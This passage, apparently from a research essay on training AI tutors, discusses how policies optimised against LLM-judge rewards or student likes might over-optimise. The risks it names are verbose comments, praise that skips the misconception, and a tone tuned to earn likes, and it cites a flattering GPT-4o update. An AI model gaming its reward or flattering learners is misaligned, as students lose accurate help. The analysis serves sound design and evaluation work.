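
None of these three feedback studies trained a policy, so we can only infer what optimisation would do. A policy trained to write biology feedback, with rewards from one of the LLMs that Furuhashi and colleagues tested, would probably learn to write exhaustive, step-by-step comments with many symbols. A student who needs one hint might then get a page of explanation. Language models already write such comments readily, so training would have many chances to reward them. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical policies on rubrics, the policies' responses similarly became longer and more complete but less accurate.

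The inference from Zhao and colleagues' results is less certain, because their LLMs graded students' answers and wrote feedback but did not judge feedback written by others. A model that seldom points out misconceptions may still score a good diagnosis highly. If it doesn't, training would favour comments that praise the student, list what is missing and suggest improvements without explaining what the student has misunderstood. A developer could test for this before training by having the judge compare pairs of comments that differ only in whether they identify the misconception.

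Replacing the LLM judge with students' likes as the reward would not prevent overoptimisation. Students reacted to only about 3% of the comments they viewed, and over 90% of their reactions were likes, so most comments would earn either no reward or the same reward. Likes also barely distinguished comments that explained an error from those that did not. A policy trained on likes might therefore stop explaining errors, or learn whatever tone earns likes. The flattering GPT-4o update, whose reward included thumbs-up ratings, suggests that the second risk is real.

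Measuring learning directly means comparing students who had a tutor with similar students who didn't, on a later test taken without help. None of the tutor or feedback studies above did this with real students. Coyne and colleagues, for example, had no tests before and after the course and no comparison group, so they report no learning gains. A simple trial needs about 250 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. A developer can test a finished tutor this way, but can't run such trials to get a reward for each of 16,000 training dialogues.
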